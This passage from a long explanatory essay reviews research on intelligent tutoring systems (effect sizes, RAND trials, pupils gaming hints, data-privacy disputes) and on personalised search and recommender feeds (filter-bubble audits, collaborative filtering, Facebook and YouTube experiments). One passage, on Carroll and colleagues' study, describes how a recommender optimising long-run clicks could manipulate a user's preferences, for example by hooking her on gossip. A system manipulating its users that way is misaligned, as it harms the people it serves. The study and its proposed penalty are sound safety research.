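These figures compare each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. The Hechinger Report's *How machine based tutoring could disrupt human tutors* stresses how far Bloom's figure fell, but it is just as striking that software did almost as well as human tutors. VanLehn did not take the 0.40 to mean that questions about reasoning make a program worse. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, he concluded that human tutors and both kinds of step-by-step software are about equally good, and that all of them beat software that marks only the answer.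 Results varied a good deal around these averages, and about a third of the 28 comparisons for software that responds to each step were not statistically significant.

James Kulik and Dexter Fletcher then pooled 50 controlled evaluations in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016). The median gain over ordinary teaching was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 75th. The average gain was 0.73 on tests written by the researchers or teachers, but only 0.13 on standardised tests, which would move the same pupil to about the 55th percentile.

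One explanation is that a home-made test covers what the software taught, while the comparison class may have spent its time on something else. For example, in 1997 Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues reported on an early trial of the algebra tutor in Pittsburgh. Pupils who had used it scored 15 per cent higher than comparison classes on standardised tests, and 100 per cent higher on tests of the problem-solving the course set out to teach. The second figure may well reflect a real gain, because a standardised test can easily miss what a good course has taught, but it does not show that these pupils were twice as good at mathematics.

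In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper reviewed 26 reports, published between 1997 and 2010, on school mathematics only. They found no harm and perhaps a small benefit, with average effects between 0.01 and 0.09. Benefits were larger in studies that lasted less than a school year, which suggests some of the gain comes from novelty. Pupils with low marks gained less than other pupils. Skinner had promised the reverse. He expected machines to do away with cases like the child who seems to have no mathematical ability because he had measles when the class learned fractions.

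The largest trial of the Cognitive Tutor tested it under ordinary conditions. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation recruited 147 schools in seven US states, with over 18,000 pupils taking part. They grouped similar schools together, then randomly chose which would use Cognitive Tutor Algebra I for two years and which would keep their usual course. Pupils on the new course normally spent about two days a week on the software and three on lessons with the course's textbook. All the pupils sat the same algebra exam, which the software's makers had not written.

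In the first year, pupils on the new course did no better than the others. In the second year, when the teachers taught the course to new classes, high-school pupils scored about 0.20 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The estimated gain for middle schools was about as large but could have been due to chance. Perhaps teachers needed a year to learn to run the course. The trial tested software, textbook and teacher training together, so it can't show how much the adaptation contributed.

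The clearest evidence of harm is an earlier RAND trial that Pane and colleagues published in 2010. Pupils in eight Maryland high schools who took the Cognitive Tutor geometry course scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than pupils on the usual course. Many teachers found it hard to teach in the way the course required. A good program can therefore leave pupils worse off if it replaces lessons that their teachers were better at giving.

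The gains were generally smaller than promised. Software can match a human tutor in researchers' own studies and give pupils a modest advantage in ordinary schools, though not always.

These results also bear on the fear of rote learning. The Pittsburgh pupils gained most on problem-solving tests, where pupils who had only memorised facts should do badly, and RAND's algebra pupils did not fall behind on a general exam. Nobody seems to have checked this for the 1960s programs that Linfield had in mind, which mostly used single words and short answers.

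### Did pupils let the machine do the work?

Pupils looked for short cuts from the beginning. The programs for the first device Leedham tried cost £2 each, so he saved them by having the children write their answers on separate forms. This gave the children a good chance to cheat, and many did. Skinner's machine locked shut until the pupil had finished, which stopped anyone from reading ahead. According to Bob Johnstone's history of computers in schools, quoted in Hack Education (2015), bright pupils bored by the tiny steps found ways round the programs and disabled the machines with chewing gum.

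Ryan Baker, then at Carnegie Mellon, studied what happened when the program gave pupils the answers. The Cognitive Tutor offers a series of increasingly explicit hints, and the last nearly always contains the answer. A pupil can click through them without reading, or type in 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts a number. Baker calls this gaming the system. In 2004 he and his colleagues published observations of 70 pupils using a Cognitive Tutor lesson, and compared how the pupils spent their time with their results on a test afterwards.

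Pupils spent about 3 per cent of their time gaming, and observers saw about a quarter of them do it at least once. Pupils spent far longer chatting or doing nothing, but gaming had a much stronger link with poor results. Its correlation with the test score was about −0.38, which corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how much the pupils knew at the start.

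This does not prove that gaming caused the poor results, since a pupil who is already lost has the most reason to game the program. Baker's group later found that some pupils gamed and still did well, apparently because they skipped steps they already understood. Pupils who gamed the hardest steps did badly. Knowledge tracing is a partial defence, because the program counts a pupil's first attempt at each step and treats a request for a hint as a wrong answer. A pupil who games a step therefore gets more practice at it, but can game the extra practice too.

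Baker and his colleagues then added a cartoon dog named Scooter to the software. Scooter looked displeased when a pupil gamed the system, and gave the pupil extra exercises on the skipped steps. Pupils with Scooter gamed less, and those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming pupils usually did. So some of the harm came from the software's design, and its designers could reduce that harm.

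The broader fear was that pupils would depend on the machine and do badly without it. The exams in the RAND trials are a fair test of this, because pupils sat them without hints. The algebra pupils did as well as or better than the comparison pupils, but the geometry pupils did worse. Designers of good teaching machines planned for the help to disappear. SAKI's lights went out as the trainee improved. Skinner taught four lines of poetry by removing a few more letters in each frame, until after about twenty frames the student could recite them with nothing on the page. Satnavs, and chatbots that write complete answers on request, do not reduce their help as the user gains experience.

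### Were teachers replaced, and were pupils lonely?

American public schools had about 26 pupils for each teacher in 1960 and about 16 in 2010. Schools adopted and dropped teaching machines and their successors in those fifty years without reducing the number of teachers. A few schools did use software to save on staff. Rocketship, a chain of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) that began in California, had children spend part of the day in computer labs, where lower-paid assistants supervised them. The Cognitive Tutor course relied on teachers for most of the week, and RAND's results suggest that it needed teachers who knew how to use it.

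Leedham found that when half a class used the machines, the children soon reached different points in the program, and managing this was extra work. He concluded that programs suited individuals and small groups better than whole classes.

It is harder to say whether pupils were lonely. The best-known complaints concern Summit Learning, an online programme that grew out of a chain of Californian charter schools. Facebook engineers helped build it, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the charity of Facebook's founder and his wife, supported it. Pupils worked through playlists of online material at their own speed and regularly met a teacher one-to-one. The programme was free, and by 2019 about 380 schools used it. It let pupils set their own pace more than it adapted to them, so it was more like Skinner's machine than the Cognitive Tutor.

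In November 2018 pupils at a Brooklyn high school walked out in protest against Summit, saying they spent hours at a screen and learned little. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported similar protests in two Kansas towns. Parents said their children came home with headaches and felt anxious, and one girl had asked to take her father's hunting earmuffs to class to shut out the other children, since she now did most of her work alone. In a survey of parents at one of the middle schools, 77 per cent of those who replied did not want their child in a class that used Summit. The programme's leaders answered that it included group projects and plenty of time with teachers, and that most schools that tried it were keeping it.

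Angry parents are more likely to fill in a survey, and a school that has just changed its whole way of teaching would probably get complaints whatever the software did. A trial could have settled the matter, but Summit paid researchers at Harvard to design one and then decided not to run it. The other trials in this section measured marks, not friendships or loneliness, so the published research would not show whether programmes like Summit isolated children.

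### What happened to the records?

An adaptive tool needs a record of its user. For knowledge tracing, the record can be just the pupil's answers and one number for each skill. inBloom, a non-profit organisation that opened in 2013 with $100 million from the Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, planned a much larger one. It offered American states a shared store of pupil records that many companies' teaching software could use, but it did not teach pupils itself.

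The store could hold more than 400 kinds of information, including disabilities, family relationships and reasons for leaving school. Leonie Haimson, who runs the campaign group Class Size Matters in New York, led the opposition. She and other parents objected that states would hand over private details without asking families, and that companies might misuse the data or hackers might steal it. One state after another withdrew. New York, the last large partner, passed a law forbidding its education department to share data with such a store, and inBloom announced in April 2014 that it would close.

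Parents feared that inBloom's data would be stolen or misused. No such harm came to light, perhaps because they stopped the project in time. But they were right that the plan went far beyond what teaching required, since the knowledge-tracing formula does not use a child's disciplinary history or family circumstances.

Summit drew similar objections. In 2020 Faith Boninger and colleagues at the National Education Policy Center, a research group in Colorado, reported that Summit's agreements with schools gave it wide rights to collect pupils' data for as long as it liked, and that they could find no good evidence for its claims of success. They were concerned about what Summit was allowed to do, and did not show that it had harmed anyone. A clearer case came in 2023, when the US Federal Trade Commission accused Edmodo, an online classroom service that many schools used, of collecting children's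 personal data without their parents' permission and using it to sell advertising. Edmodo was not an adaptive tutor, but its case shows that an educational company can use children's data commercially.

On the scale set out earlier, the fears that pupils would let the machine do the work and that companies would put children under surveillance came partly true. The fears that machines would replace teachers and reduce learning to rote did not come true. The fear that schooling would become mechanised and lonely was never properly tested.

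## Did personalised search and recommendation hide opposing views?

Adaptive teaching machines used a pupil's past answers to choose the next question. Search engines, online shops and news sites later used people's clicks and purchases to choose what to show each of them, which is known as personalisation. Critics feared that people would stop coming across views they disagreed with. Researchers can check this by comparing what appears on different people's screens, without measuring whether it changed anyone's mind.

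### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Personalised news began as a hope. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, predicted software that would read every newspaper, follow every broadcast and write a summary for one reader. *Less Is More*, an entry in Elon University's database of predictions about the internet, quotes his description of a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", which he called The Daily Me. He expected people to prefer The Daily Us on a Sunday afternoon, with a crossword and stories they had not known would interest them. According to another Elon University entry, he imagined a knob for turning personalisation up or down and a slider for moving political stories to the left or right.

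In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about the Daily Me. The book's abstract describes readers who find in the opinion pages "only the opinions with which you agree". His essay *Democracy and the Internet*, from the same year, argued that democracy needs people to encounter things they did not choose and to share some experiences. Someone leafing through a city newspaper, for example, may read a story about Germany or about crime in Los Angeles that he would never have asked for. Most of Sunstein's examples were services whose users did the filtering themselves, such as Zatso.com, where people picked the topics for a personal newscast. He presented this as a danger, not a certainty, and wrote in the paperback edition that the internet was on balance good for democracy.

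Google launched a personalised version of its search engine in 2004 and merged it into the main one a year later. In December 2009 it extended personalisation to people who had not signed in. eWeek's *Google Opens Personalized Results to All* reported that Google would keep up to 180 days of searches and clicks linked to each browser, and that people who did not want personalised results had to opt out.

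The activist Eli Pariser concluded in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that "there is no standard Google anymore". He used the title phrase to mean a personalised supply of information that hides what its user would disagree with. He thought a scientist who supported stem-cell research and an activist who opposed it might get "diametrically opposed results" when searching for "stem cells", and that an environmental activist and an oil executive might get different results for "proof of climate change". IAPP's *Users need internet control* (2011) quotes his stronger warning in the *New York Times* about an internet offering "only information that reflects your already-established point of view".

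Pariser thought the filter bubble differed from a partisan newspaper or television channel in three ways: each person is alone in it, can't see it, and never chose to enter it. Negroponte's reader would have controlled the personalisation, and Sunstein's would at least have chosen what to receive.

Pariser's evidence was thin. In spring 2010, during the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, he asked two friends to search for "BP". One got news of the spill and the other got investment information. But both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the north-eastern United States, so the example does not show that Google sorted results by politics. He also noticed that links from his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook feed, and he thought this was because he clicked on them less often. When Jacob Weisberg of the online magazine Slate asked five people to run the same searches in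 2011, their results were very similar. These anecdotes involved too few people to settle the question either way.

### How early recommenders worked

A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will like or click and ranks items accordingly. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built an early one, Tapestry, to cope with large volumes of e-mail, and described it in 1992. Readers could attach notes to messages, and colleagues could ask for every message that a particular person had replied to or marked as interesting. The team called this collaborative filtering. It worked well in an office, where people knew whose judgement they trusted.

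GroupLens, which Paul Resnick, John Riedl and colleagues described in 1994, served readers of Usenet, a worldwide collection of online discussion groups. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the software found people whose past ratings had agreed with theirs, even if they did not know one another.

Suppose the software has to guess how a reader would rate an article she has not seen. Her past ratings match those of reader B closely, which gives B a weight of 0.9, and match those of reader C only loosely, which gives C a weight of 0.3. B gave the article 5 and C gave it 2. The forecast is the weighted average of their ratings:

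(0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 5.1 ÷ 1.2 = 4.25

GroupLens also adjusted for some people giving higher ratings than others. If B's average rating is 4 and C's is 3, a 5 from B is one point above B's average and a 2 from C is one point below C's. The weighted average of these differences is (0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 1) ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. Adding this to the reader's average, say 3, gives a forecast of 3.5.

The formula can sort people politically even though it contains nothing about an article's subject or politics. If readers who share her views all give high marks to the same columnists, those columnists will rise to the top of her list, while columnists from the other side will get low forecasts, or none if nobody like her has rated them. The formula can also expose her to opposing views. If B shares her love of sailing but votes for another party, it may recommend B's favourite columns to her. According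 to Harvard Magazine, Sunstein counted the collaborative filtering at Amazon and Netflix among the tools of the Daily Me. Pariser likewise described filters that use what a person has liked and what similar people like.

### Do two people get different results?

To measure how much Google and Bing personalise their results, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, first had to account for differences unrelated to the user. A search engine's index changes constantly, its data centres hold slightly different copies, and the company tests changes on some users. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included the chain's shops in Hawaii.

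The researchers recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts to run a list of searches. At the same time, they ran each search from fresh accounts with no history. Results differed a little even among the fresh accounts, so the researchers counted only differences beyond that level as personalisation. On average, personalisation changed 11.7 per cent of Google results, a little over one link on a page of ten, and 15.8 per cent of Bing results. Results varied most near the bottom of the page and in searches on political issues, news and local businesses.

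The researchers then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time and compared their results for 120 searches. Only the user's location and whether they had signed in had a measurable effect. The account's past searches, clicks and browsing made no measurable difference. This counts against Pariser, because a search engine would have to infer a person's views from that history to create a filter bubble.

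The team calls its figures a lower bound and warns that search companies often change their methods. An invented account with little history may also give Google less data for personalising results than a real account with ten years of it.

For *What did you see?*, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) collected search results from real accounts in Germany. In the five weeks before the federal election of September 2017, more than 1,500 volunteers ran a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News for the names of seven parties and nine leading politicians. The plug-in searched at fixed times, every four hours if the browser was open, and sent the first page of results to the researchers.

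Krafft and colleagues argue that a filter bubble is dangerous only if the results are highly personalised, overlap little between groups, and are political and one-sided, and the people who see them have few other sources of information. The other conditions hardly matter if personalisation is low. Personalisation was low among volunteers who searched for the same name. They saw mostly the same links, and many of the remaining differences were regional, such as the website of a party's local branch.

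The volunteers chose to take part, many after reading about the project in the news magazine *Spiegel*, so they were not representative of Germans. The plug-in also searched for the same sixteen names for everybody. Searching for a party by name usually returns that party's website whatever the user's politics, so this was an easier test for Google than a search on a disputed question.

*You can't see what you can't see* (Lai and Luczak-Roesch, 2019) did find relevant results missing. The researchers asked 30 public officials in New Zealand to run two work-related searches on their office computers. They repeated the searches on a simulated computer with no search history, and again through Startpage, a service that passes on Google's results without identifying the user, over Tor, a network that hides where the user is. The officials then rated the top ten links from each search as relevant,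 perhaps relevant or not relevant.

Between 6 and 7 per cent of the links from the clean computer were relevant and missing from the official's own page. For Startpage over Tor, the figure was between 17 and 20 per cent. The study's summary mentions only the highest figure, in the claim that people may miss up to 20 per cent of relevant information.

Much of the gap between those two sets of figures probably comes from location, because Google could still tell that the clean computer was in New Zealand. In the second search, the officials rated an average of 6.6 of their own ten links as relevant, compared with 6.2 of the ten from Startpage. With only ten links each, any two different pages are likely to leave out something useful that the other includes. The officials also gave the same link a different rating in 16 to 20 per cent of cases. They were looking for information for their jobs,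 so the study shows that personalisation changes which useful links people see, but not that it hides opposing opinions.

### Did people with different politics see different news?

The best test of Pariser's prediction compares committed supporters of opposing parties as they search for whatever they like. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature*, 2023) did this during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that saved the Google pages they saw. The researchers also recorded which results people clicked and which other websites they visited. The 2022 version covers the Google pages of 276 people in the first election and 459 in the second. The published version covers 275 and 418, according to Northeastern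 University.

They scored each news site by who shared its links on Twitter, from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites scored | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the Google pages they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Sites they clicked on from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

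In 2020 Google showed the two groups nearly the same mixture, with a gap about as large as the difference between the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. The gap widened when people chose what to read, and what the two groups visited differed as much as Fox News and Breitbart, a site well to the right of Fox.

The small gap between the Google results that people of different parties saw was mostly not due to what Google knew about them. After Robertson and colleagues allowed for age, other personal characteristics and search terms, the results had hardly any consistent link with party. But strong Republicans clicked on more right-leaning sites than independents did, even after the researchers allowed for search terms.

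The pattern was similar for sites with poor editorial standards, which appeared on about 2 per cent of the Google pages people saw in 2018 and less than 1 per cent in 2020. Google did not show more of these sites to strong Republicans than to strong Democrats, but strong Republicans visited more of them. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, says in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that Google shows such material evenly to people of different politics, but that this "doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook", since they still show it.

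The study covered only desktop computers and only the first page of results. It scored whole websites, so two people who saw opposite opinion columns in the same newspaper would count as having seen the same thing. People who let researchers watch their browsing may also not be typical.

*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) suggests that search may even bring news sites a more politically mixed audience. The study placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much each news site's visitors varied. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search. This does not show that each reader saw more varied views, because a site can have visitors from left and right who each read only that site.

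In the most recent audit, from the Netherlands, nearly 400 people let a browser extension run searches automatically for three months on several search engines, including Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The University of Twente announced in 2026 that results had varied greatly by user, search engine and time. The differences sometimes matched people's age, education or politics, but they kept changing, and the researchers concluded that search engines do not put people in fixed bubbles.

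This sounds like more variation than the earlier audits found, but the university's announcement gives no figures, so it is hard to compare them. Some of the variation may come from sources that Hannák and colleagues took care to subtract, such as index updates and tests on some users. These differences would come and go, much as the Dutch ones did. A person whose results leaned one way on Monday and another on Thursday would not be in Pariser's bubble, though she and her neighbour might still see different results on the same day.

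### People narrow their own searches

A search engine that treats everybody alike still gives people different pages if they type different words. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people said what they believed about topics such as caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, then wrote the words they would type into Google to learn more. An assistant who did not know the study's purpose rated which way each search leaned.

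Most of the searches were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9 per cent for crime rates to 34 per cent for the economic effects of coronavirus, and these searches tended to lean towards what the person already believed. The correlation between belief and search was between 0.13 and 0.24, depending on the topic. It rose to 0.34, which accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation, when people asked about the health effects of a food or drink they had picked themselves. Only 8 per cent of that group said they had meant to confirm their beliefs.

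To test whether wording mattered, the researchers randomly assigned people to search for phrases such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups held different opinions, with an effect size (d) of 1.39 for nuclear energy and 0.29 for crime rates. In a check with searches about caffeine, the researchers secretly showed everyone the same balanced page regardless of the assigned phrase, and the difference disappeared. So people's opinions differed because they saw different pages, not because of the phrases alone.

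People also use one-sided search terms outside experiments. Of the 73 most common Google searches about caffeine, 26 per cent leaned towards its benefits or its dangers. After the American election of November 2020, people in states with more Republican voters were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won", with a correlation of 0.53 across states.

Leung and Urminsky also tried to broaden what people saw. Asking them to search a second time did not help, apparently because they searched in much the same way again. Changing the results worked better. When a custom search engine alternated results for the user's own words with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", people rated the mixed page as useful and relevant as results for their own words alone. They did not seem to prefer the narrower page, although Pariser thought filters would spread because customers reward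 relevance.

Leung listed the limits of the effect in an interview for Dolan's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble* (2025). It occurs only when differently worded searches on a topic bring up different pages. Search companies may already have balanced the results for some controversial topics, and after a big news event everyone may type the same words. Many of the experiments were about caffeine, on which few people hold partisan views. Robertson's volunteers, searching in their own words during two elections, saw only slightly different news, so people may narrow their own results less on politics than on health.

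These findings fit Sunstein's warning better than Pariser's. Sunstein expected people to use their new powers of choice to avoid disagreement, and they do something like that when they type a search or click a result, though often unintentionally. Pariser expected the same search to return very different results for different people. However, Google can also influence what users search for by suggesting ways to finish a search as they type.

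### What the audits miss

Search is the easiest adaptive tool to audit, because researchers can enter the same words from any number of accounts and compare the pages. A social media feed has no search words to repeat, and it depends on the user's friends, the accounts she follows and everything she has clicked, so no outsider can create a matching account for comparison. Krafft's team said it could not run a similar investigation of social networks in 2017 because the networks did not give researchers suitable access to the data.

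Most of what is known about social media feeds comes from studies that needed the help of the companies that run them. In 2015 three Facebook researchers, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, published a study of 10.1 million Facebook users who had stated their politics on their profiles. They compared the news that users' friends had shared with the news that Facebook's ranking showed them. Ranking reduced the amount of news from the other side by about 5 per cent for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals. Users' own choices about what to click reduced it by a further 17 per cent for conservatives and 6 per cent for liberals. The researchers stressed that individual choice mattered more, but among liberals ranking had the slightly larger effect.

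Outside academics later got similar data from Meta, Facebook's owner. In 2023, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues reported on the political news that 208 million American users could have seen, saw and responded to around the 2020 election. Liberal and conservative audiences were already highly separated in the news available to them. The separation was greater in the news they saw after Facebook's ranking, and greater still in what they clicked on or shared. Pariser was therefore partly right about his missing conservative friends. Ranking did make people less likely to see opposing views, but much of the separation already existed because of the friends and pages they had chosen.

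Video has had less scrutiny of this kind. Researchers who study YouTube's recommendations have mostly asked whether they lead viewers towards extreme channels, not whether they leave out opposing views. Many people watch short videos in phone apps, and the browser extensions in these audits collected nothing from phones. University of Twente's *The Influence of Search Engines on Polarization in Our Society* told volunteers they could not install its extension on a phone or tablet.

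Outsiders also can't see what a company has inferred about a user or which items it considered and left out, and they have good reason not to read people's private messages, where friends also share news. The automatic searches in the German and Dutch projects didn't cover the questions people come up with themselves. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their links, and the Dutch researchers warn that these make differences between users harder to see, because two people could get the same links under summaries with different emphases.

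The fear that personalisation would hide opposing views did not come true for search, came partly true for Facebook's feed, and was never properly tested for video.

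## Did recommender systems change what people want or believe?

Facebook's ranking hid a little of the other side's news, which matters most if it changes the feed's users. Critics fear a feedback loop in which a recommender system learns from a user's clicks, but she can click only on what it has shown her. Each round might push her a little further, until she wants or believes things she otherwise would not have.

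In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci went further than Pariser, writing that YouTube recommends videos in a way that "appears to constantly up the stakes", so that someone who starts with a mild video ends with an extreme one. Liu, Hu and colleagues call this the rabbit hole in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). Its recommendations stay on the user's side, as in a filter bubble, but also become more extreme.

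A recommender might change a person's tastes, her opinions on political issues, or her feelings about people who vote differently. Evidence about one of these effects is weak evidence about the others.

### How a feed can narrow while tastes stay the same

Suppose a video app offers only cooking and football. Its user likes both equally and watches whatever comes up. The app starts with one recorded click for each topic, then picks each new video's topic at random, in proportion to past clicks.

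The first video is equally likely to be about cooking or football. If it is about cooking, the record becomes two clicks to one, and the next video has a two in three chance of being about cooking. The chance that both videos are about cooking is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are about football is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. If a fair coin chose each video, she would get one of each half the time.

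The same pattern holds however long she watches. After three videos, she is equally likely to have seen none, one, two or three about cooking. After 99, each number from 0 to 99 has a one in a hundred chance. In the long run, cooking's share of her viewing is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. So one user in five ends up with a mix at least as lopsided as 90 to 10, for or against cooking, and one in two with a mix at least as lopsided as 75 to 25.

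Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya, who described drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. Early draws matter most. The second video can change cooking's share of the record a lot, but after a thousand videos one more click changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Anyone reading this user's record would conclude that she loves cooking and is bored by football, though she would happily watch either. Real recommenders use much more information than click counts, but they usually put the item with the highest forecast first, which can make the narrowing worse. If the app always chose the topic with more clicks, it would show her only one topic from the second video onwards. Designers can weaken the loop by having the system occasionally try other topics.

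A user's feed can be narrow even if her tastes are not. To find out whether her tastes have changed, someone would have to offer her a balanced set of options outside the feed and see what she picks.

### Did recommenders change people's tastes?

The GroupLens researchers, who built the early recommender for Usenet, also ran MovieLens, a website that recommends films. In *Is Seeing Believing?* (2003), Dan Cosley and colleagues asked MovieLens users to rate films they had rated before. The site showed a forecast of the user's rating beside some films, and the researchers had deliberately made some forecasts too high or too low. New ratings moved towards the forecast whether or not it was accurate, though users tended to notice when a system's forecasts were wrong.

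*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, tested whether seeing a recommender system's rating changes people's own ratings. Participants saw a rating that supposedly came from such a system, then watched a television programme. They rated it immediately afterwards, because people asked about an old film might have forgotten what they thought of it. The researchers had set the displayed rating high for some people and low for others. Those who saw a high rating rated the programme higher, though they may not have liked it more. The effect was weaker when participants had reason to think the system unreliable. In another experiment, the more the researchers raised or lowered the displayed rating, the more people's own ratings shifted in the same direction.

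These results show a feedback loop. If a forecast is a little too high, users rate the film a little too high, and those ratings make the forecast look accurate. But the experiments measured only how people rated one item, minutes after seeing a predicted rating. Someone can give a film four stars because the site predicted four and still choose different kinds of films the next week.

Tien Nguyen and colleagues studied a longer period in *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), using MovieLens records. They measured how varied the recommended films were by comparing the descriptive tags users had attached to them. The recommendations became slightly narrower over time, as feared. However, users who followed them narrowed their viewing less than users who ignored them, and enjoyed the films more. Users chose for themselves whether to follow the recommendations, so the two groups may have differed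 from the start. Still, the result suggests that people also narrow their viewing on their own.

The most worrying possibility is that a system could gain by changing what its users like. Micah Carroll and colleagues explain how in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader clicks on 50 per cent of the stories in a varied feed. She clicks on only 30 per cent of celebrity gossip stories, but would click on 80 per cent if she became obsessed with gossip. A system that aims for the next click keeps offering variety, because she is more likely to click on it. A system that plans for the next hundred stories might show her only gossip. If ten gossip stories are enough to get her hooked, it can expect 10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 75 clicks, against 50 from variety.

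A recommender system can manipulate people without being programmed to, if it is good at finding whatever produces the most clicks over a long period. Carroll's team showed in simulations that this can happen, and that a designer can reduce it by penalising the system for moving users' preferences further than they would have moved by themselves. The simulated users were computer models, however, and nobody knows how easily a feed can change a real person's tastes.

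A proper test would randomly assign people to a personalised or an unpersonalised service for a year or more, then measure what they chose elsewhere. None of these studies did that. They show that a recommender can sway a rating and that a feed can narrow, which is less than critics feared.

### Does a less one-sided feed make people more moderate?

Researchers have run much better tests of whether recommender systems change political opinions. Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta staff changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers. Meta could not block publication of the results.

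*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 users in which Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. Like-minded sources supplied about 54 per cent of what the comparison group saw and 36 per cent of what the treated group saw. Politically neutral sources filled much of the freed space, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The treated users also saw less uncivil language.

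The treated users' attitudes did not measurably change. The researchers had chosen eight measures in advance, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. They could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. An effect that size would move the average treated user from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of untreated users.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with ones that showed the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer slurs and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. After three months, their political knowledge, their opinions on issues and their feelings about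 the other party had not changed significantly. In another experiment, Facebook removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and this did not change attitudes either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with the political scientist Andy Guess.

These large, careful experiments are strong evidence against the idea that switching off the ranking would quickly reduce polarisation. They are weaker evidence about what the ranking had already done, because many volunteers had used Facebook for years and three months of a different feed might not undo the effects of those years. For ethical reasons, Nyhan's team reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, so its experiment could not show what a more one-sided feed does.

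### Does a more one-sided feed push people further?

Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and made its recommendations more one-sided for some participants. In four experiments, 8,883 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, participants chose each new video from four recommendations. Some were offered two videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and two on the other side, while the rest were offered three on the same side and one on the other.

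The slanted menu changed what people watched. Conservatives who had it chose liberal videos about 12 percentage points less often, roughly the change expected if they had picked at random from each menu. The gap was about 6 points for liberals. People somewhat favoured their own side whichever menu they had.

People's opinions hardly changed. In one of the three experiments, the slanted menu made conservatives slightly more conservative, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved by 0.05. Almost all the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole by assigning some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, and again Liu's team found no substantial change. In the recommendations the team had collected from YouTube, extreme videos led, on average, to slightly more moderate ones.

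The average participant watched for 23 minutes, much longer than in most experiments on persuasion but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu's team says it can't rule out effects from long use, effects on a few vulnerable people, or effects from earlier versions of YouTube's system. For ethical reasons, the team also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines, which are among those that worry critics most.

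In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* (2025), Ludwig, Müller and colleagues found a clearer effect. They built a news recommender and tested it on 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, using only articles about migration. Participants read five articles, choosing each from a new set of six. One group chose from articles that people with similar politics had liked, a second from an even mixture of those and articles that other groups had liked, and a third from articles picked at random.

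The like-minded recommender made people's opinions on migration more extreme than random articles did, in both countries. Ludwig's team concludes that this happened only among moderates. From the team's figures, the effect for someone at the exact centre works out to about 0.19 standard deviations. Moderates may have more room to move, and one-sided news may be more of a change for them. But the difference between moderates and others was not statistically significant in either country, so the team's conclusion is weaker than it sounds.

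It is also unclear how much the slant mattered. Left-wing participants in Germany read an average of 2.84 agreeable articles out of five with the like-minded recommender and 2.82 with the mixed one, because they made up the difference through their choices. Only right-wing participants read a clearly more one-sided selection with the like-minded version. That version did not make people in either country more hostile to other parties. In Germany, the mixed version made moderates less hostile and people with extreme views more hostile, so offering the other side's news may not suit everyone.

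### Do hostile posts make people hostile?

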